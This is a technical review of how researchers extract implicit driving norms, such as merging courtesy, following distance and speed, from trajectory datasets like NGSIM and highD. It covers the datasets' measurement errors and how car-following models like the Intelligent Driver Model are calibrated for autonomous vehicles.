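# Learning Implicit Driving Rules from Recordings of Human Traffic

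## Implicit driving rules and how they can be observed

Implicit driving rules are patterns of driving that road users expect of one another but that the law does not state, or does not state exactly. Drivers use them to decide how closely to follow, how fast to drive in traffic, and when to let another driver merge. Traffic law leaves much of everyday driving undecided, so engineers who build autonomous vehicles try to extract these rules from recordings of ordinary traffic.

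Suppose, for example, that a car on a British slip road is 50 m from the point where its lane meets the motorway and is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). Another car, already in the left-hand lane, is 90 m from the same point and travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). If both hold their speed, the joining car reaches that point after 2.5 seconds and the motorway car gets there half a second later, going 10 m/s faster, so at least one driver has to adjust. Under rule 259 in *Motorways (253 to 274)*, a section of the Highway Code, Britain's official guide for road users, the joining driver should give priority to traffic already on the motorway and match its speed. The rule contains no instruction for the motorway driver, who may hold her speed, slow down or move into the next lane.

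Motorists still have a convention for this. The car magazine What Car?, in *Who has right of way at slip roads?*, confirms that drivers on the motorway have right of way, but advises those in the first lane to look well ahead and move over for joining traffic, unless that would force others to change speed or position. German law comes closer to requiring this kind of cooperation. Under § 11(3) of the road traffic regulations, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO)* (2013), drivers must waive their priority when the traffic situation requires it, and other drivers may rely on the waiver only after reaching an understanding with the person who waives. The provision does not specify how drivers can reach that understanding at motorway speed.

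### Written rules, implicit rules and regularities

A written rule appears in a statute, regulation or official code. A regularity is a pattern that is common in the data, whether or not anyone expects or approves of it. An implicit rule is one that other people expect a driver to follow, and they are surprised or annoyed when the driver doesn't. Researchers can count regularities directly from the positions and speeds in a recording, but they have to infer expectations.

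That inference can be wrong even when the pattern is perfect. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond RMSE*, analysed merges in NGSIM, a set of recordings from American freeways. For each merge they computed the lead time, which is the difference between the two vehicles' expected arrival times at the merge point (half a second in the example above). The vehicle with a clear lead always went first. Drivers following a rule of first come, first served would produce this pattern, but so would drivers who ignored each other completely. Srinivasan and colleagues also tested three models that predict where vehicles will go next. One predicts each vehicle's movement without considering the others, and it still reproduced the pattern almost exactly (R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match).

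They then looked for courteous lane changes, in which a freeway driver changes lanes to let someone merge. They counted every lane change by the freeway vehicle shortly before a merge as potentially courteous, and tested whether the frequency differed when the two vehicles were due to arrive within one second of each other. On US 101, it differed significantly when they looked back five seconds from the merge (p = 0.0367). On the more congested I-80, they found no significant difference at any look-back time. Five look-back times on two freeways make ten comparisons, so one modest p-value is weak evidence. Even a stronger result would not establish the motive, since a driver may also change lanes to maintain speed or to get away from someone merging aggressively.

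The convention that What Car? recommends is rare on the roads where researchers have counted it. In *Modeling the Lane-Change Reactions to Merging Vehicles for Highway On-Ramp Simulations*, Holley, D'sa and colleagues (2024) followed drivers who were just behind a merging car and had another lane to move into. In the United States 80 of 3,411 changed lanes (2.3%), and in Germany 55 of 702 (7.8%). Drivers may still be expected to move over, because the study kept only those who stayed within 60 m of the merging car for more than five seconds, which would have excluded most drivers who looked ahead and moved over early. Drivers who made room by slowing down count among those who stayed in lane.

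Labels can also introduce an unnoticed assumption about motive. *On Social Interactions of Merging Behaviors at Highway On-Ramps in Congested Traffic* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) sorts merges at a crowded Chinese on-ramp into 789 "courteous" and 288 "rude" ones by a purely geometric criterion. A merge counts as rude if the car that ends up directly ahead of the merging vehicle was still behind it when the merging vehicle's front wheel first crossed the lane line, which means that the car overtook during the merge. Under rule 259 of the British Highway Code, the overtaking driver would merely have been using her priority. She may also not have noticed the merging vehicle at all.

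What people do before an event is better evidence of what they expect. For *Driving behaviour at motorway ramps and weaving segments*, van Beinum, Farah and colleagues (2018) filmed 14 Dutch motorway ramps and weaving sections from a helicopter and studied how surrounding drivers change lane or speed in anticipation of vehicles about to merge or leave. A driver who prepares for a merge before it starts presumably expects it. Researchers can also ask drivers what they would do and what they would resent, which cameras can't record.

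### Distance, speed and yielding

Most of the rules that researchers extract concern distance, speed or yielding. The law treats the three quite differently.

Traffic law often has no rule for yielding. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving*, a review by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), gives the example of a lane change in congested traffic, where the law forbids a collision but no provision describes how drivers should cooperate or compete to open a gap. One exception is § 7(4) of the German traffic regulations, which applies where a lane ends and requires drivers in the continuing lane to let the others in one at a time, immediately before the road narrows. Where drivers merge this way without such a law, zip merging is an implicit rule, so what counts as implicit depends on the country.

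The law on following distance is vague for cars. Under § 4(1) of the German regulations, drivers must as a rule stay far enough back to stop behind the vehicle ahead even if it brakes suddenly. The paragraph gives no number for cars, and the distance required depends on reaction time, brakes and road surface. Lorries over 3.5 tonnes must keep at least 50 m back on autobahns at speeds above 50 km/h. Under British rule 260, drivers should "keep a safe distance" and increase it in the wet, on ice or in fog. In practice, car drivers have settled on their own following distances, which can be observed in recordings of traffic.

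Speed limits are clear rules that drivers break. The Highway Code marks legal duties with MUST or MUST NOT, and rule 261 on speed limits is one of them. Wang and colleagues' 2022 review gives the highway speed limit as its example of a law that drivers do not strictly follow. On a road where most drivers exceed the limit, usual behaviour contradicts the written rule, and a car that obeys it is the exception. The law also leaves some choice of speed to drivers. German autobahns have no general limit for passenger cars, but § 3 requires drivers to adapt their speed to the road, traffic, visibility and weather, and not to obstruct the flow of traffic by driving slowly without good reason.

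### How researchers record traffic

Naturalistic driving data are recordings of ordinary driving in which nobody gave the drivers a task or instructions. Researchers usually turn them into a trajectory dataset, a table giving the position and speed of every vehicle on a stretch of road many times a second. Software finds each vehicle in every video frame or laser scan, links these detections into a track, converts the track into positions in metres along the road, and calculates speed from the change in position.

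A drone hovering over a motorway has the cleanest view of traffic, because no lorry hides the car beside it and few drivers notice that they are being filmed. The German datasets highD (open motorway) and exiD (entries and exits) both come from drones. However, the drone films only a short stretch of road, which each vehicle crosses in seconds. In *Lane change behavior on motorways based on naturalistic trajectory data*, Hofinger and Fellendorf (2023) used both datasets and had to exclude lane changes that were already under way when the vehicle entered the frame, because they could not classify the driver's purpose.

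Roadside cameras and lidars (sensors that measure distance with laser pulses) can run for longer. For their American data, Holley and colleagues put two lidars on masts at each of eight on-ramps, one near the merge and one further along, and recorded for several hours per site. They chose the sites unusually carefully for a trajectory study, first surveying more than 50,000 ramps across the country so that the eight would cover most of the range in slope, lane count, length of acceleration lane and speed difference.

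Researchers also use instrumented cars, which are fitted with cameras, radar and other sensors and driven by volunteers for weeks or months. These recordings can show whether a person follows closely every day or only when late for work, which drone footage cannot do because it captures each driver only once. However, the sensors cover only nearby vehicles, and the volunteers know they are being recorded.

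Autonomous vehicles also collect this kind of data as a by-product, in large amounts and on ordinary streets. Their sensors sit at roof height or below, so other vehicles block part of the scene. Holley and colleagues preferred fixed sensors and drones for this reason, since they needed to keep every relevant nearby vehicle in view long enough to understand why a driver did or did not change lanes. People may also drive differently around a car that is visibly driving itself.

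### Time headway, time to collision and gap

We can define the basic measures using the two cars in the slip road example. Both cars are 5 m long, and when the joining car reaches the merge point, the motorway car is 15 m short of it.

Time headway is the time between the vehicle ahead passing a point and the vehicle behind reaching it. Here it is 15 m divided by 30 m/s, or 0.5 seconds. The gap is the distance from the rear bumper of the car in front to the front bumper of the one behind, which is 10 m here.

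Time to collision is the time until the two would touch if both kept their present speed and course:

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{\text{gap}}{v_{\text{follower}} - v_{\text{leader}}} = \frac{10}{30 - 20} = 1.0 \text{ s}$$

If the joining driver accelerates and the motorway driver eases off until both travel at 25 m/s, with 20 m between the bumpers, the headway is 25/25 = 1.0 second. Time to collision is no longer defined, because the gap is not closing. Headway therefore indicates how much time the follower would have if the leader braked hard, whereas time to collision indicates whether the two are already on course to crash. A driver can tailgate at a steady distance for a long time without a low time to collision.

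Published formulas differ in small ways that matter when comparing results. Srinivasan and colleagues divide the difference in position by the difference in speed without subtracting vehicle length, so the 1.0 second above would become 1.5 seconds. In the 2020 merging study, Wang and colleagues subtract half the length of each vehicle, which gives the bumper-to-bumper figure. Some researchers measure headway from the leader's rear bumper and call it a net time gap.

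For merging, turning and crossing, researchers want to know the critical gap, the shortest gap in traffic that a given driver would accept. A recording doesn't show this value directly. If a driver rejects a gap of 0.8 seconds and accepts one of 1.4 seconds, the critical gap is somewhere in between. Researchers therefore estimate a typical value from many accepted and rejected gaps. For lane changes they classed as cooperative, Hofinger and Fellendorf estimated a critical gap of 0.68 seconds to the next vehicle behind in the new lane. They inferred which lane changes were cooperative, counting those where the driver seemed to be influenced by a vehicle ahead in the lane to the right but not by the vehicle directly ahead.

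### Why developers want these rules

An autonomous vehicle has to predict what the people around it will do, but prediction software can score well on average and still miss important driving habits. Srinivasan and colleagues tested three models. The one with the smallest position error (about 4.5 m after five seconds) also predicted the fewest lane changes in merges. None of the three reproduced the difference that human drivers showed on US 101. A vehicle that plans with such a model may brake for a conflict that the other driver is about to resolve.

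The vehicle also has to be predictable to others. Wang and colleagues' 2022 review gives the example of a car that waits a full three seconds at every stop sign, while the drivers around it wonder why it does not move. Dong, van Arem and Farah (2025), in *Toward developing socially compliant automated vehicles*, define socially compliant driving as behaving predictably and meeting other road users' expectations, including those set by informal rules and local driving culture. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) adds that a physically safe but socially awkward vehicle can still disrupt traffic and provoke risky reactions. Several of the experts interviewed for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) wanted automated vehicles to follow traffic rules as people understand and apply them in everyday situations,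 but one of them wanted the vehicle to stop at a red light even on an empty road, out of respect for shared norms. None of this justifies copying illegal habits, and the 2022 review explicitly rejects that interpretation.

The third reason is that software needs numbers where the law gives only descriptions such as "a safe distance". A car-following model, an equation that gives a driver's acceleration from speed, gap and the speed of the vehicle ahead, requires a value for the preferred headway. Holley and colleagues used 1.6 seconds, with a gap of 2 m at standstill. Neither figure follows from the legal wording, so a developer has to take such values from human driving or justify them in some other way.

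A team that wants a merging rule for its vehicle would first choose recordings that contain enough merges and check their quality. It would measure headways, gaps and arrival times, and infer from them which drivers give way to whom and what they lose by doing so. It would then compare the result with traffic law and published safety standards, because some driving habits are illegal or dangerous. Next, it would decide which habits the vehicle should adopt and test them on other roads, where the American and German lane-change rates above already give reason for caution. Finally, the regulator will want evidence that the vehicle is safe with the rule in place.

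## Choosing and checking a dataset

A developer first needs recordings of the situation the rule covers. highD is suitable for studying following distance but is a poor source for merging rules, because its drones recorded mostly open motorway. The widely used datasets also differ in how accurate their position data is and in which places, hours and drivers they leave out.

| Dataset | Place and date | Amount | Recording and accuracy | What is missing |
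|---|---|---|---|---|
| highD | Six motorway sites near Cologne, 2017–18 | 16.5 h, 110,000 vehicles | Drone, mean error under 3 cm | Night, bad weather, city traffic |
| NGSIM | Two freeways and two streets in California and Atlanta, 2005–06 | Freeways: 1.5 h, 9,206 vehicles | Fixed cameras, errors can exceed 1 m | Free-flowing freeway traffic |
| inD | German junctions, released 2020 | 10 h | Drone | Motorways |
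| INTERACTION | Junctions, roundabouts and merges in several countries, released 2019 | 16 h | Drone | Long views of each driver |
| Waymo Open Motion | Six US cities, released 2021 | 574 h in 20-second segments | Vehicle sensors, some overlapping detections | Hidden and distant vehicles |
| nuPlan | Four cities in the US and Asia, released 2021 | 1,500 h | Vehicle sensors, few implausible values | Hidden and distant vehicles |
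| 100-Car | United States, published 2006 | Millions of miles | Instrumented cars | Most of the surrounding traffic |
| SHRP 2 | United States, 2010–12 | 3,150 volunteers | Instrumented cars with radar and driver video | Most of the surrounding traffic, free public access |

The figures for highD and the NGSIM freeways come from *The highD Dataset* (Krajewski, Bock and colleagues, 2018). *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations* (Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues, 2024) lists the hours for inD, INTERACTION, Waymo and nuPlan. Hours are not comparable between rows. A drone films everyone on its stretch of road, so highD's 16.5 hours of video contain 447 hours of driving, whereas an hour in an instrumented car covers one driver and whatever is nearby. 100-Car and SHRP 2 are worth including because they contain crashes, although *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning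 for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) notes that crashes are few even in millions of miles of driving.

Datasets from 2025 and 2026 fill some of the gaps. For *The Swarm Intelligence Freeway-Urban Trajectories (SWIFTraj) Dataset* (2026), Han, Ji and colleagues flew 16 drones as a swarm, which can cover a longer stretch of road than one drone, and made the data free to download. *SinD 2.0* (2026) covers junctions with traffic lights in several cities, to add the crossing traffic and unprotected turns that NGSIM's freeways and highD lack. *FLUID* (2025) also covers conflicts at such junctions. *VRUD* (2026) covers vehicles among pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, and *HetroD* (2026) covers traffic that mixes many kinds of road user. *LoRFT* (2026) is a benchmark for reconstructing long tracks from fixed highway cameras, a task that NGSIM's software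 failed at.

A recently released dataset may still contain older recordings. *An interactive enhanced driving dataset for autonomous driving* (2026) combines five earlier datasets, including Lyft Level 5, the noisiest of the four datasets that Kurenkov and colleagues analysed.

### Errors in NGSIM

NGSIM was built to support models of individual driver behaviour, according to the US Federal Highway Administration's *Interstate 80 Freeway Dataset* (2006). It became the standard source for such work. In *A critical evaluation of the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) vehicle trajectory dataset*, Coifman and Li (2017) write that the vast majority of the previous decade's empirical advances relied on it, and that cleaning the published files cannot correct its errors.

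Some of the errors are obvious. In the raw data from one I-80 recording, 13% of accelerations exceed 3 m/s² and 7% are decelerations harder than 5 m/s². In 7% of cases, the smallest spacing between a vehicle and the one ahead is negative, which would mean the two overlap. Punzo, Montanino and Ciuffo (2014) report these figures in *Exploring the impact of microscopic features of traffic on macroscopic patterns*. They also found 19 journal articles since 2012 that used NGSIM trajectories, only five of which had filtered the data.

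Montanino and Punzo tried to repair that recording in *Trajectory data reconstruction and simulation-based validation against macroscopic traffic patterns* (2015). Their procedure deletes the points with impossible accelerations and smooths the remaining noise. It rebuilds each missing stretch so that the vehicle covers the same distance within the physical limits of a car, then smooths the result again. It also adjusts vehicles that follow one another so that none overlap. The corrections to position had a standard deviation of 0.52 m.

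The repair hardly changed the parameters of fitted car-following models but changed those of lane-changing models. Simulated traffic also reproduced the real congestion better with parameters from the repaired data. That is indirect evidence, as Montanino and Punzo acknowledge, because nobody knows the vehicles' true paths.

For *Partial trajectory method to align and validate successive video cameras* (2024), Coifman and Li returned to NGSIM's video and traced more than 2,500 vehicles by hand through the seven cameras above I-80. They found that the views of successive cameras overlapped by 1.1 to 3.7 m, depending on the camera pair and lane. NGSIM's researchers had assumed that each view began exactly where the previous one ended, so the published tracks count the overlapping road twice and every vehicle seems to speed up as it crosses a boundary. The scale also differed by up to 5% between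 neighbouring cameras.

This weakens the reassuring result about car-following models. Montanino and Punzo compared raw tracks with repaired versions of the same tracks. A repair that preserves the distance travelled also keeps any road that the original software counted twice, so comparing the two versions cannot reveal that error.

The hand-traced tracks, which cover about 17 minutes of I-80, are the better choice for studying following distance. They are less useful for studying lane changes because Coifman and Li kept NGSIM's original sideways positions and lane-change times.

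### How an error of one metre spreads

Take a car travelling at a steady 10 m/s, with its position recorded every 0.1 seconds, and suppose that one position is 1 m too far forward. Researchers commonly calculate speed and acceleration from neighbouring positions:

$$v(t)=\frac{x(t+\Delta t)-x(t-\Delta t)}{2\,\Delta t},\qquad a(t)=\frac{x(t+\Delta t)-2x(t)+x(t-\Delta t)}{\Delta t^{2}}$$

The calculated speed is 10 + 1/0.2 = 15 m/s just before the bad point and 5 m/s just after it. The acceleration at the bad point is −2/0.01 = −200 m/s², about twenty times a car's hardest possible braking.

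Usually every position is slightly wrong. Thiemann, Treiber and Kesting (2008), in *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data*, derive what happens when the errors are random, with standard deviation σₓ, and independent from one frame to the next:

$$\sigma_v=\frac{\sigma_x}{\sqrt{2}\,\Delta t},\qquad \sigma_a=\frac{\sqrt{6}\,\sigma_x}{\Delta t^{2}}$$

If position errors were independent from frame to frame, an error of 0.5 m, about the size of Montanino and Punzo's corrections, would produce errors of 3.5 m/s in speed and 122 m/s² in acceleration. The real noise in NGSIM is lower, since Punzo and colleagues found that errors in neighbouring frames are similar. The time step matters as much as the position error. At highD's 25 frames a second, independent position errors of only 3 cm would produce errors of 0.5 m/s and 46 m/s², so Krajewski and colleagues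 smoothed their tracks before publishing them.

Smoothing can distort the recorded maneuvers. Thiemann and colleagues averaged the NGSIM data with smoothing widths of 0.5 seconds for positions, 1 second for speeds and 4 seconds for accelerations. A 4-second width flattens short, hard braking, and too much smoothing of sideways position makes lane changes look longer than they were.

Slow errors are harder to notice. If a recorded position drifts 1 m forward over one second and back over the next, the speed is on average 1 m/s too high and then 1 m/s too low. The driver appears to brake at about 2 m/s², which is ordinary. Coifman and Li (2022) warn in *A New Method for Validating and Generating Vehicle Trajectories* that tests for unreasonable values miss such errors. The recorded position of one lorry in their NGSIM sample ranged from 1.2 m behind its true position to 7.3 m ahead of it within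 a single 80 m view.

If a second car follows the first, both at about 10 m/s and with their front bumpers 10 m apart, the time headway is 1.0 second. If the two positions are each off by 1 m in opposite directions, the recorded headway is 0.8 or 1.2 seconds. Time to collision is more sensitive to errors. With cars 5 m long and the follower closing at 1 m/s, the time to collision is 5 seconds, but a speed error of 1 m/s changes that to 2.5 seconds or makes the gap appear constant.

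Random errors mostly cancel in an average headway, but they inflate the number of very short ones. Suppose that headways at 10 m/s follow a bell curve with a mean of 1.8 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds, so that 0.6% of drivers follow at less than 0.8 seconds. Independent position errors of 1 m in both cars add 0.14 seconds of noise, which raises the recorded share to 0.9%. A study of tailgating would then overcount tailgaters by about half.

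NGSIM counts some road twice at camera boundaries, and even averaging does not remove the resulting error. When the leader has crossed a boundary and the follower has not, the recorded spacing is 1.1 to 3.7 m too long, which adds 0.1 to 0.4 seconds to the headway at 10 m/s.

### What accurate recordings leave out

Even if a dataset recorded every vehicle's position perfectly, it would cover only a limited selection of driving. In highD, the typical vehicle is in view for 13.6 seconds on a section of road about 420 m long, which is too short to reveal a driver's habits.

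Short road sections also distort the sample of manoeuvres. Krajewski and colleagues found more than 11,000 lane changes, of which only 5,600 took place entirely within the frame. A car at 30 m/s crosses a 420 m section in 14 seconds, so a 4-second lane change is complete only if it starts in the first 10 seconds, and an 8-second one only if it starts in the first 6. If drivers start at random points, the 8-second lane change is 40% less likely to be complete, and averaging only complete lane changes will underestimate how long they take.

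A large number of vehicles can make results look more certain than they are. highD's 110,000 vehicles come from 60 recordings at six sites around one city, all made in sunny, windless weather between 8 am and 5 pm. The NGSIM freeway data cover three 15-minute periods on each road. Drivers at one site share a speed limit, a gradient and the same next exit, so a confidence interval that treats them as independent is too narrow. Resampling whole sites instead of single vehicles gives a more realistic interval, though with six sites it will be wide. Lorries make up about a fifth of highD and 3% of the NGSIM freeway data, so a difference in average headway between the two datasets may not reflect a difference between German and American car drivers.

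Recordings made from above don't show whether a driver had noticed a merging car, was reading a message or wanted the next exit. SHRP 2 is better here because cameras in its cars also filmed the driver, but its volunteers may not represent drivers in general. Trajectory tables also don't show whether a person was controlling the speed, so a car on adaptive cruise control looks like a human driver with very steady habits. An exception is the data from Mahmassani, Monzer and colleagues, who deliberately recorded cars with known levels of automation on American highways.

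Congestion creates a different problem, because drivers in a queue do not choose their speed. No vehicle in the NGSIM freeway data averaged more than 75 km/h, although the limit was 105 km/h. Someone who took those speeds as a norm would wrongly conclude that drivers in California prefer to travel well below the limit.

Researchers studying speed can include only vehicles with a clear road ahead, which highD's classification of free driving makes easy. Alternatively, they can drop slow vehicles. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (Bogdoll, Nekolla et al., 2022) excluded vehicles below 80% of the speed limit from its analysis of the Waymo data. This removes most queues, but also anyone who chose to drive slowly, so the remaining average overestimates preferred speed.

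### Checks to run before estimating a rule

Histograms of speed and acceleration reveal the crudest faults. In an early NGSIM release, two thirds of the accelerations were beyond ±3 m/s² and were recorded as exactly 3 or −3, so the histogram has a tall bar at each end. In later releases, the speeds cluster at values about 0.7 m/s apart. *Microscopic Calibration and Validation of Car-Following Models* (2014) also lists negative speeds, sudden sideways jumps, and accelerations that change sign implausibly often as faults.

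The share of extreme values is a quick way to compare datasets. Kurenkov and colleagues flagged accelerations beyond 6 m/s² in 9.6% of the road users in Lyft's training data and 1.3% of those in nuPlan's. In DeepUrban, which was recorded by drones, the share rounded to zero. Some speeds in the Lyft data approached 100 m/s, or 360 km/h.

Overlapping vehicles are a more serious problem for a study of headway, because they look like extreme tailgaters. Bogdoll and colleagues found that the number of drivers in their Waymo results rose again at the shortest distances, and traced this to scenes in which detected vehicles overlapped. Some overlaps are real, so someone should look at the video before deleting them. Where the on-ramp joins I-80, for example, the lane is more than 5.5 m wide and two cars sometimes drive side by side in it.

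Other faults appear only when the data are checked along the road or over time. A plot of median speed against position should be fairly smooth, but in NGSIM it has peaks near the camera boundaries. Integrating a vehicle's recorded speed over time should give the distance it covered. If it doesn't, the columns of the table are inconsistent. *On the assessment of vehicle trajectory data accuracy* (2011) applies consistency checks to all the NGSIM data and also analyses jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Tracking software can also confuse two vehicles. *Spatial-Temporal Map Vehicle Trajectory Detection Using Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2022) describes an NGSIM vehicle that was assigned another vehicle's identity after changing lane. In the table, such a vehicle may stop mid-road or jump to another place, and a study of lane changes would attribute the manoeuvre to the wrong driver.

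Speed limits need a separate check. Krajewski and colleagues entered them by hand for each lane. Bogdoll and colleagues gave each vehicle the limit of the nearest lane centre line within 10 m. They chose this generous distance because some lanes on the map had no centre line. Ten metres is about the width of three lanes, so a car on a side road could receive the main road's limit. This error shows up as a whole lane of drivers who seem to exceed the limit by a similar margin. On an autobahn, an empty speed limit field may mean that there is no limit or that nobody recorded it, so the two cases need different codes.

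A team should compare the tracks of a sample of vehicles with the original video, which for NGSIM is available through the US government's page *Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) Vehicle Trajectories and Supporting Data*. To do this quickly, Coifman and Li take the same line of pixels along a lane from every frame and place the lines side by side, so that each vehicle leaves a sloping stripe. They then shift each line by the vehicle's reported position. If the track is right, the stripe becomes flat, and any remaining wobble is the position error.

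Finally, the team can repeat its estimate with a different smoothing width. If this alone changes the typical headway by 0.2 seconds, the data cannot support a following rule stated to a tenth of a second.

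## Measuring following distance and speed

Once the tracks are accurate enough, a team can measure how closely people follow and how fast they want to drive. The team first has to filter the data, because many of the recorded headways and speeds are not ones the driver chose.

### Isolating steady following

Researchers keep only stretches of steady following, because a driver 200 m behind the next car is not following it, and when a car has just cut in, the driver who cut in chose the headway. Li and Yang (2025), in *Data-driven analysis of ACC car-following time gaps for different driving contexts*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, applied this filter to highD, exiD and recordings from Volvo Cars. They kept a stretch of driving only if the leader stayed the same, the follower stayed in lane, the two speeds differed by less than 5%, accelerations stayed below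 0.2 m/s², the headway was under 4 seconds and the distance was under 100 m.

Li and Yang checked these rules against a hidden Markov model, which sorts moments of driving into states without predefined labels. In the highD dataset at 20–25 m/s, 70% of the moments that satisfied the rules also fell into the model's two steady-following states. 53% of the moments in those states satisfied the rules, so the rules are stricter than the model. For speeds above 30 m/s, they recommend relaxing the acceleration limit to 0.5 m/s².

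The 100 m distance limit distorts comparisons between speeds. A gap of 100 m is 4 seconds of headway at 25 m/s but 2.9 seconds at 35 m/s. The filter therefore discards long headways in fast traffic that it would keep in slower traffic, which lowers the average headway at high speed.

The team also has to decide what counts as one observation. Suppose one driver follows for 20 seconds at a headway of 1 second, and another for 5 seconds at a headway of 2 seconds. The average over video frames is 1.2 seconds, but the average over drivers is 1.5. For a norm, the average over drivers is usually better, because a driver shouldn't count more for staying longer behind the same car. Using each driver's shortest headway instead makes drivers appear to follow much more closely. *Highway traffic data* (2019), an analysis of highD, switched to counting all frames after a surprisingly large share of vehicles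 fell below the German legal threshold in at least one frame.

### Typical headways and what shifts them

In the inner lane of highD's two-lane sites, Li and Yang found a mean headway of 1.19 seconds at speeds above 20 m/s, with the middle half of the values between 0.75 and 1.50 seconds. The mean varied little with speed, staying between 1.17 and 1.21 seconds in all four speed groups, although the 100 m limit may have masked an increase. The choice of data affects the mean more than speed does. At 20–25 m/s, the mean is 1.18 seconds in this baseline but 1.54 seconds in the thesis's comparison of lanes, for what appears to be the same lane and speed.

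For NGSIM, *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports headways from 1,341 car-following events. They fit a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the headway follows a bell curve, here with mean μ = 0.4226 and standard deviation σ = 0.4365. Such a distribution has a long tail on the right, so its peak, median and mean differ:

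$$\text{peak}=e^{\mu-\sigma^2}=1.26\text{ s},\qquad \text{median}=e^{\mu}=1.53\text{ s},\qquad \text{mean}=e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2}=1.68\text{ s}$$

All three could pass for "the typical headway in California", and all three describe drivers in congestion.

The lognormal shape is an assumption. *Single-vehicle data of highway traffic*, an analysis from the 1990s, found that headways had a main peak at 0.8 seconds and a second at 1.8. The short headways came from platoons of fast cars driving nearly bumper to bumper, and the longer ones roughly match the recommended two seconds. A lognormal curve has only one peak, so it would merge these two habits. According to *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (2026), headways at 9–34 km/h fit an ex-Gaussian distribution better. This is the distribution of the sum of a bell-curve variable and an exponential one, and the exponential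 part changes with speed. A single curve for all speeds would therefore be wrong even if it fitted the pooled data well.

To find out what shifts the headway, researchers compare groups of drivers that differ in one condition and match in the others. Li and Yang report these differences:

| Condition | Mean headway | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Following a lorry instead of a car | 0.3 to 0.5 s longer | highD, outermost lane |
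| Following a lorry instead of a car | 0 to 0.3 s longer, depending on speed | Volvo Cars, outermost lane |
| Outer instead of inner lane, 20–25 m/s | 2.38 s instead of 1.54 s | highD, two-lane sites |
| Darkness instead of light | About 0.2 s longer | Volvo Cars |
| Vehicle present in the adjacent acceleration lane | 2.15 s instead of 1.65 s | exiD, one group has only 12 vehicles |

The result for lorries is the most convincing because it appears in both datasets, but Li and Yang cite earlier research in which car drivers preferred shorter headways behind lorries. The lane difference may reflect who uses each lane more than how one driver adapts. The result for darkness comes from professional test drivers, who follow the rules more closely than most people.

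Traffic density is harder to interpret. Li and Yang trained a model to predict headway from the driver's surroundings, then shuffled one input at a time to see how much the predictions worsened. Density mattered most in exiD and second most, after lighting, in the Volvo data. But density is partly a measure of headway itself. If cars at 25 m/s keep 1.5 seconds apart, there are 27 of them per kilometre of lane, and at 3 seconds there are 13. Close following therefore produces high density as well as resulting from it. A team can reduce this problem by measuring density in the other lanes or further down the road.

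The model's accuracy may also be overstated. It explained about 99% of the variation in the test data, but two of the three exiD speed groups contained only 27 and 28 vehicles. If frames from the same vehicle were in both the training and test data, the model could have scored that well by memorising individual vehicles.

The highD and Volvo recordings can't show how much more room drivers leave in wet weather. highD contains only fine days, and the Volvo data has too few stretches with the wipers on to show an effect. To measure it, a team would have to film the same road on wet and dry days and compare drivers at equal speeds, since people also slow down in rain.

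### The Intelligent Driver Model

A headway distribution describes how far back drivers stay, but a vehicle also has to react when the gap changes. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), one of the most popular car-following models, covers both:

$$\dot v=a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{4}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right],\qquad s^*=s_0+vT+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Here v is the driver's speed, v₀ is her desired speed, s is the gap to the car ahead, and Δv is the speed at which she is approaching it. The parameter a is her maximum acceleration, and b is the deceleration she finds comfortable. On an empty road, the last term in the brackets vanishes, and she accelerates until she reaches v₀. If the gap is shorter than the desired gap s*, that term exceeds 1 and she brakes.

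Two parameters set the safe gap in steady traffic: the standstill gap s₀ and the time gap T. When the driver is closing in, a and b matter too. With the values that Holley and colleagues used (s₀ = 2 m, T = 1.6 s), a driver at 25 m/s wants a gap of 42 m behind a car at the same speed. If she is closing at 5 m/s, with a = 1.5 m/s² and b = 2 m/s², she wants another 36 m. Raising b to 6 m/s² cuts this extra distance to 21 m, because a driver willing to brake hard needs less room.

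It is tempting to read T directly from the recorded headways, but the model's equilibrium gap is longer than s*. Setting the acceleration and Δv to zero gives

$$s=\frac{s_0+vT}{\sqrt{1-(v/v_0)^4}}$$

With a desired speed of 33.3 m/s (120 km/h), the driver in the example settles 51 m behind the leader, a time gap of 2.0 seconds instead of 1.6. A driver with T = 1.8 seconds and a desired speed of 40 m/s would also settle at 51 m, so steady following alone isn't enough to distinguish the two.

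Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Vehicle's Impact on Traffic*, simulated 20-second drives with known parameters and tried to recover those parameters from the data. They recovered T reasonably well even from steady following, but not most of the other parameters. More varied drives gave better results, though some parameters were still off by more than 10%. *Twenty-Five Years of the Intelligent Driver Model* (2025), a review, lists the difficulty of identifying parameters as one reason researchers have made little progress in fitting versions of the model with random variation.

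### Why a good fit need not recover safe behaviour

To fit the IDM, researchers usually simulate the follower behind the recorded leader and adjust the parameters until the simulated gap matches the recorded one. A small error means that the model reproduces the gap, but the driver's own idea of a safe gap may still differ from the fitted s*.

Adjenughwure, Tejada and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Oriented Calibration and Evaluation of the Intelligent Driver Model*, examined this with 3,395 stretches of following from drone video of a Dutch motorway and 136 from a driving simulator. They counted a driver as complying whenever her gap was at least s*, her time gap at least T and her speed at most v₀, using the values fitted to her own driving. They tested both the IDM and a variant, IDM+, in which only the more restrictive of the two terms in the brackets applies. Both models reproduced the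 gaps with similar errors, but in the drone data the median compliance was 55% or 58% of the time under the IDM (the paper gives both figures) and 38% under IDM+.

Part of that difference probably comes from the equations. In equilibrium, an IDM driver stays farther back than s*, as the 51 m and 42 m above show. An IDM+ driver settles exactly at s*, so moving even slightly closer counts as a violation.

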